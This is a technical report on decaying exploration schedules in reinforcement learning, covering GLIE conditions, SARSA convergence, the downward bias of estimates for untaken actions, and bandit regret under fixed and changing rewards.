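# Decaying exploration schedules and the accuracy of a deployed agent's estimates of untaken actions

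## How an agent comes to misjudge actions it does not take

A decaying exploration schedule makes a learning agent take some of its actions at random, at a rate that falls towards zero as the agent gains experience. The random actions provide evidence about options the agent would otherwise not try. If the rate falls slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any option, but its behaviour still settles on what it judges best, the schedule is GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"). Such schedules exist because an agent that sees only the results of its own choices can indefinitely misjudge the options it rejects.

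### States, actions and values

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard model, in which the agent observes a state at each step, such as a position on a board, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that earns the most total reward on average. This total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1.

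The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The agent has to estimate these values. The greedy action is the one with the highest current estimate, and a greedy agent always takes it. An ε-greedy agent takes it with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. These random choices are called forced exploration, and ε is the exploration rate.

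Learning methods differ in which policy they assume the agent will follow after an action. An on-policy method estimates values under the policy the agent is following, including its random steps. An off-policy method estimates them under another policy, typically the best one, regardless of what the agent does while learning. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) compares the two using a simple algorithm of each kind. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the on-policy algorithm SARSA shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning, which is off-policy, shifts it towards r plus γ times the highest estimate in s′, as if the agent were sure to take the best action next.

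The difference can change which action is better. In a three-state example from the same paper, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of the agent's actions are random, the second is worth more, 58.8 to 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random step can lose the agent a lot of reward. Off-policy learning still requires the agent to explore. Q-learning's convergence guarantee, for example, holds only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

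A bandit is the special case with a single state. The agent's actions do not affect what it faces next, so the value of an action is its mean reward. Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

### How a greedy agent locks itself out

In a bandit with two actions, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.7 on average. A greedy agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.3, its one try of B gives 0, and the agent estimates B at 0 and A at 0.5. A's average stays at 0.5, so the agent never tries B again and never corrects its estimate of B. It gets 0.2 less reward per step, on average, than it would by taking B.

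Even after a good first draw, the agent can abandon B if an early run of failures pushes B's average below 0.5. B's successes minus its failures form a random walk that steps up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. The chance that such a walk ever falls below zero is 0.3/0.7, so an agent that breaks ties at random permanently abandons the better action in three runs out of seven.

An agent can still fail when it starts with more than one sample of each action. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that starts with N samples of each of two actions that pay 0 or 1. It proves that the chance of failure is at least of the order of 1/√N when the gap between the two means is smaller than about 1/√N. This is much larger than the chance that every sample of the better action comes out 0, which is the most obvious way to fail and soon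 becomes very unlikely as N grows. For wider gaps, the bound shrinks exponentially in N times the squared gap. Initial data thus protect fairly well against large mistakes but poorly against small ones.

Knowing how the actions' rewards are related can help an agent more than data. In the example, an agent that knew the two means add up to 1.2 could infer B's 0.7 from A's steady 0.5. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when such knowledge helps, for problems with finitely many possible reward patterns. The answer depends on whether there is a decoy, a false model of the rewards that is right about the mean reward of its own best action, even though that action is actually inferior. Without the knowledge that the means add up to 1.2, a model in which B's mean reward is only 0.3 is a decoy, because A is the best action in that model and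 its mean reward is 0.5 there too, so taking A can never expose the error. If a decoy exists, a greedy agent that starts with one sample of each action has some chance, possibly a very small one, of taking the decoy's action forever. If none exists, the agent's regret grows only logarithmically.

Greedy learning does succeed in some settings. Singh and colleagues mention a backgammon program that was the best in the world in its day. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) lists others, including problems with very many near-optimal actions and problems where circumstances vary enough between choices that different actions look best at different times. It also shows that greedy learning typically fails when there are two unrelated actions, even if each of a long series of users makes several choices and so has some reason of their own to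 experiment.

Language models show this pattern even when no one has programmed a greedy rule. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model assign arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw the full record before each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, the model settled on one helper within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. Training on bandit problems may not fix this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language-model policies that had lower regret after such training but permanently abandoned the best action more often than the model they started from. Choi and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

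### Why the errors run low

An agent's underestimates of an action's value last longer than its overestimates, because it takes the actions it overestimates and corrects those estimates from the results, but avoids the actions it underestimates and so gets no results from them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that a risky option produces very poor results more often than a safe option of the same average value, so such an agent drifts towards safe options and looks risk-averse without disliking risk.

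In the example, suppose the agent stops after three steps. If B failed on its first try, its average is still 0. If B succeeded, the agent has tried it again, and the average of the two tries is 0.85 in expectation. The mean estimate over all runs is therefore 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, against a true value of 0.7. If the runs continue indefinitely, the mean estimate falls to about 0.45, because in three runs out of seven the estimate has stopped changing at a value below 0.5.

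Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that this downward bias is general. Their theorem assumes that raising an action's average never makes the agent less likely to pick that action, and that the results of an action it passes over do not affect its choice among the rest. Under these conditions, the expected average of every action is at or below its true mean, with equality only if the number of times the agent tries the action does not depend on the results. Greedy and ε-greedy agents both meet the conditions. In simulations with two actions whose rewards were normally distributed with means 1 and 0.75 and variance 1, the greedy agent's averages were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, the bias nearly disappeared over long runs.

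A short formula from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, shows where the bias comes from. Let N be the number of tries of an action, M their average and μ the true mean. The expected sum of the rewards, E[MN], equals μE[N]. Rearranging gives

E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

The average runs low exactly when good results go together with more tries, which is what any reward-seeking agent brings about.

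Shin and colleagues also pointed out that the downward bias holds for an action named in advance, at a time fixed in advance. The average for the action that looks best at the end tends to be too high, because luck is part of why it looks best. A practitioner who deploys that action may be disappointed, even though every action, taken by itself, has a downward bias.

### Counterfactual calibration

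The literature has no settled name for the accuracy of an agent's estimates of the actions it does not take, so this report calls it "counterfactual calibration". The counterfactual value of an untaken action a in a state s is the average return the agent would have received by taking a and then following its policy π. The agent's error on a is its estimate minus this value. Its counterfactual calibration in s is good to within δ if no untaken action has an error larger than δ in either direction. The definition includes π because an action's value can depend on how much random behaviour comes after it, as in the three-state example. In a bandit, the value does not depend on π, and the agent that gave up on B after one try has an error of −0.7 on B.

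"Calibrated" has a different meaning in forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. This test compares forecasts with outcomes, so it cannot check an agent's estimates of the actions it rejects, which have no outcomes. The agent stuck on A would pass this test perfectly, since it expects 0.5 every time and gets it.

A counterfactual value also does not determine what an action would have yielded on a particular occasion. Shin and colleagues imagine a table, filled in before the experiment begins, with a column for each action and a cell for the reward from each try. The counterfactual value is the mean of the distribution that a column's rewards are drawn from. Whether a particular patient would have recovered on the other drug depends on a single cell that nobody observed. An agent can know that B is worth 0.7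 without knowing whether the next cell holds a 1 or a 0.

An agent can also choose well while misjudging the actions it does not take. Suppose the example had a third action, C, that always gives a reward of 0.9, and the agent had tried only C and started from guesses of 0.3 for A and 0 for B. It would take C every time and have no regret, although its estimates of A and B would both be wrong. Something similar happens with good algorithms. Nie and colleagues ran lil' UCB, a method with optimal regret that favours poorly known actions, and found that its estimate of the best action soon became accurate, while its estimates of the others could stay low over long runs. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two options that gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time. At the least random settings,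 the models chose the better option in 95% to 98% of trials and switched after at most about one in ten failures, so they earned nearly the maximum reward but learned little about the other option.

### When the error matters

While C remains available and still yields 0.9, the false estimates of A and B do not reduce the agent's reward. If C becomes unavailable, the agent switches to A, which yields 0.5, and does not try B because it estimates B's reward at less than 0.5. It then receives 0.2 less per step than it would by choosing B.

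Changes in the rewards can also make an agent misjudge actions it does not take. An agent that keeps taking C will notice if C gets worse, but not if B gets better. People have a similar difficulty, though only partly because they do not see the results of the options they pass up. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option in the second period 67% of the time if an option had been declining and 44% if it had been improving. When participants also saw the results of the unchosen option, the figures were 64% and 52%, which is roughly half the gap.

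People may also rely on the agent's estimates. Nie and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that do well early on. The sponsor may care only about finding the best treatment, but other scientists will accept the published effects of the other treatments as they are. Those effects are easier to correct afterwards if the trial recorded its propensities, the probabilities with which it assigned each treatment. Wang and colleagues raise a similar worry about people who take advice from language models, although they tested only the models and measured no effect on users. On a review site, the people who read the estimates also choose the actions. Each customer buys what the ratings favour, as in the 2023 model of Banihashem and colleagues, so a good product with a few unlucky early reviews may never get the buyers whose reviews would correct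 its rating.

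## GLIE schedules and what is proved about them

The greedy agent that gives up on B after one failure would correct its mistake if random choices made it try B again, but random choices also reduce its reward. If the agent keeps taking a random action on a tenth of its steps forever, it picks A on half of those steps and loses 0.01 per step on average, even once it knows that B is better. Singh and colleagues worked out how an agent can keep gathering evidence while the loss per step shrinks to zero, and proved that, under certain assumptions, its estimates and behaviour both become optimal.

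### The two conditions

A policy is GLIE if it meets two conditions:

1. **Infinite exploration.** The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. **Greedy in the limit.** The probability that the agent takes the greedy action tends to 1.

Infinite exploration rules out permanent mistakes. The average of a thousand tries is probably close to the true mean, but it may be far enough off to make the better action look worse. An agent that then stops trying that action never corrects the estimate. The condition applies only to states the agent visits infinitely often, because no rule for choosing actions could produce infinitely many tries in the others.

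Greediness in the limit concerns how the agent uses its estimates. An agent that always chose between A and B by tossing a coin would learn both values exactly but earn only 0.6 per step. The condition does not guarantee good behaviour by itself, because the greedy action may not be the best one. A purely greedy agent satisfies it from the first step and can still end up never choosing B.

### Why SARSA needs both conditions

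Written out in full, the two updates include a step size or learning rate α, the fraction of the way that an estimate moves towards its target:

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The Q-learning and SARSA targets differ only when the next action, a′, is not the greedy one. Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the two actions in the next state s′ are worth 10 and 2. The Q-learning target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the agent does next. The SARSA target is 9 if the agent takes the better action and 1.8 if it takes the worse one. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent takes the worse action on 5% of its visits to s′, so the average SARSA target is 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) = 8.64.

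The value 8.64 is correct for an agent that keeps exploring at that rate, but the optimal value is 9. The estimate rises to 9 only if the exploration rate falls to zero, so SARSA cannot reach the optimal values unless the policy becomes greedy in the limit. Q-learning can reach them under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state, including a uniformly random one.

A GLIE schedule is still useful with Q-learning. Singh and colleagues pointed out that earlier convergence results for Q-learning did not cover how to act while learning. With a GLIE policy, the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy as its estimates converge to the optimal values. The same holds for any other method whose estimates stay bounded and converge to those values.

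### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues is about SARSA. With probability 1, its estimates converge to the optimal action values and its policy converges to an optimal policy, if the policy is GLIE and the following also hold:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- The problem is "communicating", which means that the agent can get from every state to every other state.
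- The agent stores its estimates in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each action in each state.
- The step sizes for each entry lie between 0 and 1. They add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. The agent changes only the entry for the action it has just taken.
- The rewards have finite variance.

A step size of 1/k on the k-th try of an action meets the requirement, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. In a bandit, this step size makes the estimate an ordinary average. The infinite sum lets the agent correct a starting error of any size, and the finite sum of squares makes the random noise in the estimates shrink to zero. The proof needs infinite exploration because the step sizes for an entry cannot add up to infinity if the agent updates it only finitely often.

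The proof tracks the largest error in the table, Δ. In Q-learning, the reward in the target is right on average, and the highest estimate in the next state is wrong by at most Δ. The agent multiplies that estimate by γ, so the expected target is wrong by at most γΔ. Each update therefore pulls an entry towards a value that is on average closer to the truth than the worst entry in the table. Mathematicians call this property a contraction. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) had already used it to prove that such methods converge, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*.

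SARSA's target equals Q-learning's plus γ[Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)], which is zero when the next action is greedy and negative otherwise. For an ε-greedy agent, the average size of this term is at most γε times the spread between the highest and lowest estimates in s′. The spread stays bounded because SARSA's estimates always lie between those of two Q-learning processes that update the same entries in the same order, one using the highest estimate in the next state and the other the lowest. If Δ is the largest error in the current estimates, the expected target is therefore wrong by at most γΔ + c, where c shrinks to zero with the exploration rate. The errors then shrink to zero too, whereas a constant c could leave them at c/(1 − γ), where γΔ + c equals Δ.

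The argument also works for other learning methods. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues, 2019) applies it to projective simulation, a physics-inspired model in which an agent decides by a random walk through its memory.

The assumption that the agent can always return to every state is essential. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gives an example with one action per state in which Q-learning fails if the agent eventually leaves some state for good. Whatever the step sizes, some starting estimates leave a permanent error. Such a problem is not communicating, so the theorem does not cover it.

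### How vanishing probabilities give infinitely many tries

An exploration rate can fall to zero without the random choices ever coming to an end. Suppose the rate on the n-th visit to a state is 1/n. The chance that the agent makes no random choice from visit 101 to visit M is

(100/101) × (101/102) × … × ((M − 1)/M) = 100/M.

If the agent chooses at random with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, the chance that it makes no random choice from visit 101 through visit M is 100/M. This is 1% for M = 10,000, and it goes to zero as M grows. The same calculation works from any starting visit, so with probability 1 there is always another random choice to come. If the rate is 1/n² instead, the chance of no random choice after visit 100 is 100/101, or about 99%, however many visits follow.

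The two cases differ in whether the probabilities add up to infinity. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas say that, with probability 1, infinitely many of a sequence of independent events happen if their probabilities add up to infinity, and only finitely many happen if the sum is finite. An agent's choices are not independent, because what it does on one visit changes its estimates, which can change its probabilities on the next visit. Singh and colleagues therefore used an extended version of the lemma, which replaces each event's probability with its probability given everything that has happened so far. If these conditional probabilities of taking an action add up to infinity over the visits to a state, the agent takes the action there infinitely often.

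The last step is to show that the agent visits every state infinitely often. Suppose it visited only some of the states infinitely often. Because the problem is communicating, some action in one of those states has a positive chance of leading to a state outside them. The agent takes that action infinitely often, and the chance is the same every time, so it also reaches the outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

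### Which schedules qualify

With m actions, an ε-greedy agent takes each action with probability at least ε/m. Its schedule is therefore GLIE if ε falls to zero and the sum of ε over the visits to each state is infinite. The table shows the result of this test for six schedules, where n is the number of visits to the current state.

| Exploration rate | Expected random choices in the first million visits | Expected random choices in total | GLIE? |
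|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n | 7.2 | infinite | yes |
| 1/√n | 1,999 | infinite | yes |
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 1.6 | no |
| 0.999^n | 999 | 999 | no |
| 1 for 1,000 visits, then 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no |
| 0.05 throughout | 50,000 | infinite | no, never becomes greedy |

Singh and colleagues proved that an exploration rate of c/n satisfies GLIE for any c between 0 and 1. The schedule 1/√n also satisfies it, because it falls to zero but is never smaller than 1/n. A rate that falls towards a fixed floor above zero fails, as a constant rate does, because the policy never becomes greedy in the limit.

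The table also shows that the definition has little to do with how much an agent explores in any realistic period. An agent using 0.999^n makes far more random choices in its first million visits than one using 0.5/n, which would need about 10^867 visits to catch up. The definition therefore doesn't determine how accurate the estimates are after a realistic number of steps.

Descriptions of GLIE are often looser than the definition. Murphy gives the example of an ε-greedy policy with ε "vanishing to 0 gradually", and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also counts ε-greedy as GLIE when the agent anneals ε to zero. The multiplicative schedule 0.999^n fits both descriptions but does not meet the definition. The difference matters to engineers who rely on the theorem, as *BlinkBud* (2025) does for an earbud that detects hazards approaching from behind. The earbud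 decides when to sample camera frames using a method based on SARSA, and the paper's convergence proof consists of checking the two GLIE conditions.

Exploring first and then stopping can still be sensible. *State-Separated SARSA* (Tanimoto and Fukumizu, 2024) uses this approach in bandits where an action's reward depends on how long ago the agent last took it. During exploration, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least in the current situation. Random choices would spread the tries unevenly. With six actions and waiting times capped at six rounds, a random agent takes any given action after the longest wait in 6.7% of rounds, but after a wait of exactly five rounds in only 1.3%. In simulations, the method earned more reward than the alternatives. But if an action still looks worse than it is when exploration ends, the agent may never try it again.

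### Why the count is kept separately for each state

A schedule can fail if it depends on total time instead of visits to the current state. Suppose an agent starts every episode in state 1. In states 1 and 2 it can end the episode or continue to the next state, and it estimates that ending the episode is better. If the exploration rate in episode m is 1/m in every state, the agent reaches state 3 only when it randomly chooses to continue twice in a row, which has probability 1/(2m)². These probabilities sum to about 0.41 over all episodes, so the agent will more likely than not never reach state 3.

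With a separate visit count for each state, the exploration rate in state 2 is still high when the agent first gets there. The agent reaches state 2 infinitely often, and on the k-th visit it goes on to state 3 with probability 1/(2k). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent also reaches state 3 infinitely often.

Boyajian and colleagues used a single clock that counts episodes, so they needed a slower schedule. In the worst case, the agent has to pass through all the other states to reach a particular one, and may need to make an unlikely choice in each. Their sufficient condition therefore makes the policy turn greedy more slowly by a factor equal to the number of states.

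### Exploring without a fixed share of random choices

In Boltzmann exploration, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), so it favours actions with higher estimates, and a larger β makes it greedier. Singh and colleagues showed that Boltzmann exploration is GLIE if β = ln n / C, where n is the number of visits to the state and C is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates there. With two actions, the agent then takes the one with the lower estimate with probability 1/(n + 1), and these probabilities add up to infinity over successive visits.

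Small changes can break the guarantee. For example, doubling β makes the probability 1/(n² + 1), which has a finite sum. A designer who replaces C with an estimate of the gap therefore needs to estimate high. One advantage over ε-greedy exploration is that, with three or more actions, the agent spends more of its tries on those that look nearly as good as the best.

GLIE does not require randomness. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) describes an earlier rule of Robbins's for bandits with two actions. The agent tries each action at preset times that become increasingly sparse, and otherwise takes the action with the higher average reward so far. For example, it could try A at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and B at steps 2, 5, 10, 17, and so on. The agent's average reward converges to that of the better action.

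*Beyond Optimism* (2024) proves that, in problems with many states, an agent can be GLIE while deliberately heading for the states and actions it needs to explore. After t steps, the expected share of its time spent exploring is at most a constant times (log t)/t.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Singh and colleagues also studied persistent exploration, in which the agent never becomes greedy. They considered agents that rank the actions by estimated value and take each with a fixed probability that depends on its rank. An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε is an example.

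If such an agent uses SARSA and gives every rank a positive probability, its estimates converge, under the same conditions on the problem, the table and the step sizes, to the values of actions for an agent that will keep exploring in this way. Ranking the actions by these values gives the best policy available to an agent with those fixed probabilities. Singh and colleagues proved this by treating each possible ranking as a single action in a modified problem, where the ordinary theory of optimal policies applies.

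In their three-state example, the action that is better without exploration leads towards a dangerous state, and it becomes the worse action if half of the agent's moves are random. A SARSA agent that keeps exploring at that rate learns to avoid that action. With a GLIE schedule, it would learn to take that action once its random moves had become rare enough. A Q-learning agent learns to prefer that action at any exploration rate, even if its own random moves make it the worse one.

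Persistent exploration suits an agent whose surroundings may change, since a GLIE agent adapts more slowly as its random choices become rarer. But the proof for persistent exploration also requires the step sizes to shrink to zero. In the long run, the agent keeps giving up reward to make random choices but learns almost nothing from them, which Singh and colleagues called "somewhat self-contradictory". A constant step size would let the agent keep learning, but its estimates would stay noisy. In Nanda and Chen's analysis of Q-learning, the bound on the average squared error falls quickly at first and then levels off at a value roughly proportional to the step size.

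### Where trying everything is not enough

Some learning methods can fail to converge even if they try every action in every state infinitely often. Monte Carlo control with exploring starts begins each episode with a randomly chosen state and action and learns from the total reward of the whole episode. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (2026) gives counterexamples to its convergence, including a loop of 13 states. In each state, the agent can stay put for no reward or try to move on for a reward of 1, at the risk of ending the episode. Moving is always optimal, but with a discount factor of 0.9999, delaying it by one step reduces the return by only one part in ten thousand. The greedy policy can still cycle, with staying put appearing better first in some states and then in others.

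Convergence can also fail when the agent doesn't store its estimates in a lookup table. Large problems have too many states for a table, so agents use a function such as a neural network, in which changing one estimate changes others. Murphy describes a classic example with seven states, two actions and a reward that is always 0. The function would represent the true values exactly if all its parameters were 0. The agent takes both actions regularly but learns the values of a policy that always takes one of them, and the function's parameters grow without limit. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* notes that infinite exploration is also impossible in very large or continuous problems, because no agent can visit every state again and again.

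The theorem also gives no speed of convergence. Nanda and Chen were the first to bound that speed for Q-learning with a changing policy while assuming only that some policy can keep reaching every state. Their agent mixes uniformly random choices with a smoothed version of the greedy rule. Halving the error in its estimates takes about four times as many steps, the same factor as under a fixed policy. But the bound gets much worse as exploration decreases. Halving ε multiplies its main term by 64, even when the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. The bound is an upper limit, and typical problems may be far easier. Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with ordinary ε-greedy exploration, and the existing finite-time results for SARSA did not guarantee convergence to the optimal values.

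### Logarithmic regret in bandits

Much more is known about bandits, including how often a good agent has to try inferior actions. Lai and Robbins considered agents whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps n, whatever the actions' average rewards. They proved that, for large n, such an agent must take each inferior action at least about

ln n / D

times on average. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of the inferior action and those of the best one, which measures how quickly samples from the inferior action tell the two apart. If A gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and B did so with probability 0.7, D would be about 0.087. Over a million steps, the agent would have to take A about 160 times.

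The proof compares the real problem with one in which A is slightly better than B. If the agent has tried A too few times, its results could easily have come from either problem. So an agent that often neglected A in the real problem would sometimes neglect it in the other one, where A is the best action and neglecting it loses reward on nearly every step. Its regret there would be too high, so it cannot often neglect A in the real problem.

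A constant exploration rate is wasteful by this standard, because its regret grows in proportion to n. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that an ε-greedy agent can achieve logarithmic regret if its exploration rate is

ε = cK/(d²n),

or 1 while this formula gives more than 1. K is the number of actions, c is a constant, and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best and second-best mean rewards. For c above 5, the chance of taking a given inferior action at step n is at most about c/(d²n). Adding this up over the steps gives a total that grows like ln n. Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, in *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, had earlier derived finite-time bounds for variants of both ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration.

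In the running example, K is 2 and the gap is 0.2, so c = 6 gives a rate of 300/n. The agent chooses at random for the first 300 steps and less and less often after that. Over a million steps, its random choices lose about 270 in reward, compared with 10,000 at a constant rate of 0.1. A greedy agent that has permanently stopped taking B loses about 200,000. The schedule still makes the agent take A about 1,370 times, well above the minimum of roughly 160 for the version with random rewards, because the exploration rate does not depend on how clear the evidence has become.

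The schedule also depends on good tuning. Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 steps on seven problems with two or ten actions. With c tuned for each problem, decaying ε-greedy almost always did best, but no single value worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance dropped quickly as c moved away from its best value. When c was too small, regret grew linearly over the simulation, even though the schedule is GLIE for any positive c. The method also did worse when there were several inferior actions of very different quality, because it explores the worst actions as often as the nearly optimal ones.

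An agent that does not know the gap can explore for longer. *Control-Data Separation and Logical Condition Propagation for Efficient Inference on Probabilistic Programs* (2021) gives a common choice for bandits, ε = (K log t / t)^(1/3) at step t. This schedule is also GLIE, but its regret bound grows roughly as n^(2/3) instead of ln n. With two actions, the agent still chooses at random on about 3% of steps after a million steps, a hundred times as often as under the tuned schedule. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar exploration rate for an agent that knows in advance how many steps it will take.

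An agent can achieve logarithmic regret without knowing the gap if it accounts for how uncertain each estimate is. UCB1, which Auer and colleagues also analysed, adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus grows slowly with time and shrinks each time the agent takes the action, so the agent eventually retries every action without choosing at random.

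## How accurate a decaying schedule keeps the estimates

The convergence theorem describes an agent's estimates after an unlimited number of steps. People use the estimates much sooner, and by then a GLIE agent may hardly have tried most of its actions.

### Accuracy after a million visits

Suppose an agent has five actions in some state, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and its exploration rate on the n-th visit is 0.5/n. Random choices are uniform over the five actions, so each non-greedy action gets a forced trial with probability 0.1/n. Over n visits, that gives an action that stays non-greedy about 0.1 × ln n forced trials on average, or 1.4 after a million visits.

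The average of k such rewards has a standard error of up to 0.5/√k, so an estimate that is good to ±0.1 with 95% confidence may need about 100 trials. After one trial, the average is either 0 or 1. If the same action stays greedy throughout, each other action has a 24% chance of getting no forced trial in a million visits, and in about two runs out of three, at least one of the four other actions gets none.

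The table compares this schedule with a slower one and with a constant rate of 1%. The last column assumes that each of the other four actions is worth 0.2 less than the greedy one.

| Exploration rate | Forced trials per non-greedy action in a million visits | Visits needed for 100 trials | Reward lost in a million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n | 1.4 | about 10^434 | 1 |
| 0.5/√n | 200 | 250,000 | 160 |
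| 0.01 throughout | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1,600 |

Each forced trial of an inferior action loses 0.2 in reward, so 100 trials of each of the four lose 80 under any schedule. The first schedule loses little only because it gathers almost no information. A larger constant helps. The tuned rate of 300/n in the earlier two-action example gave the inferior action about 1,370 trials in a million steps. But under any rate of the form c/n, the number of trials eventually grows like ln n, so the error shrinks like 1/√(ln n). Halving the error then requires raising the number of visits to the fourth power, for example from a million to 10^24.

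Engineers often avoid the problem by setting a minimum exploration rate. In *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026), the agent multiplies ε by a fixed factor at each step until ε reaches a minimum, so exploration never stops. With a factor of 0.999, ε falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.01 in about 4,600 steps. Such an agent is not GLIE, but after a million visits it has far more data on its other actions than the GLIE agent with the 0.5/n schedule.

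### When the values change

The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose the greedy action is worth 0.6, and after a million visits another action's value rises from 0.3 to 0.9. To expect one more forced trial of the improved action, the agent needs about 2 × 10^10 further visits under the 0.5/n schedule, about 10,000 under the 0.5/√n schedule, and 500 at the 1% rate.

Even with new trials, an estimate that averages the whole history changes slowly because it still includes the old results. At the 1% rate, the agent has about 2,000 old results with a mean of 0.3. It needs about 2,000 new ones with a mean of 0.9 to raise the average to 0.6, which takes another million visits. The shrinking step sizes in the convergence theorem of Singh and colleagues have the same effect, so an agent that uses them will relearn slowly even if it explores often.

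Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proved that no constant exploration rate solves this problem for an agent that averages its whole history. For every ε, the agent loses at least T/8 in reward over T steps in some environment that changes at most once. In their main example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0, until about halfway through, when a second action starts to give 1. The agent's average for the second action stays below 0.5 until the new ones outnumber the old zeros. The agent collects both at the same rate, so if the periods before and after the change are equally long, there is at least an even chance that the ones never outnumber the zeros. A higher ε collects ones faster after the change, but it also collects more zeros before it.

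A constant step size removes this inertia. With a step size of 0.05, the estimate of the improved action rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after about 14 trials, or 7,000 visits at the 1% rate. But random noise then keeps the estimate off by up to about 0.08 on average.

### What bandit theory recommends for changing rewards

An agent that does very well in a fixed environment can do badly in a changing one. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) shows that an agent's regret after a change can be at least of order T divided by its regret without changes. UCB1 has logarithmic regret in a fixed bandit, so its regret after a change can be at least of order T/ln T. No agent can keep its regret below order √T in both cases.

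Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB, one that gives older results exponentially less weight and one that uses only the results from the last τ steps. When an action goes untried, its old results lose weight or drop out, so its uncertainty bonus grows again and the agent retries it. They tested both versions in a simulation of 10,000 steps with three actions, where the third action's chance of reward jumped from 0.4 to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. UCB1 detected the improvement quickly because it had few results for that action, which gave the action a large bonus. After the fall, it took very long to return to the best action because 2,000 steps of good results kept the third action's average high. Both modified versions spent much less time on the wrong action.

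These remedies require the designer to decide how much to forget. Older results make an estimate less noisy but may be out of date. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) made this trade-off precise with a "variation budget" V, which limits the sum, over all T steps, of the largest change in any action's mean reward at each step. The budget covers both slow drift and sudden jumps. With K actions, the worst-case regret of any agent grows at least like (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), compared with √T for a fixed environment. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

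Their algorithm, Rexp3, comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It divides time into batches, discards everything it has learned at the start of each batch, and makes a fixed share of its choices uniformly at random. For five actions, a million steps and a budget of 1, the formulas give batches of about 20,000 steps and a random share of about 1.5%. Each action then gets about 60 random trials per batch, enough to estimate its value to within about ±0.13. This accuracy is modest, but the estimates stay current because the agent gathers new evidence in each of the 50 batches. The designer must know T and V beforehand.

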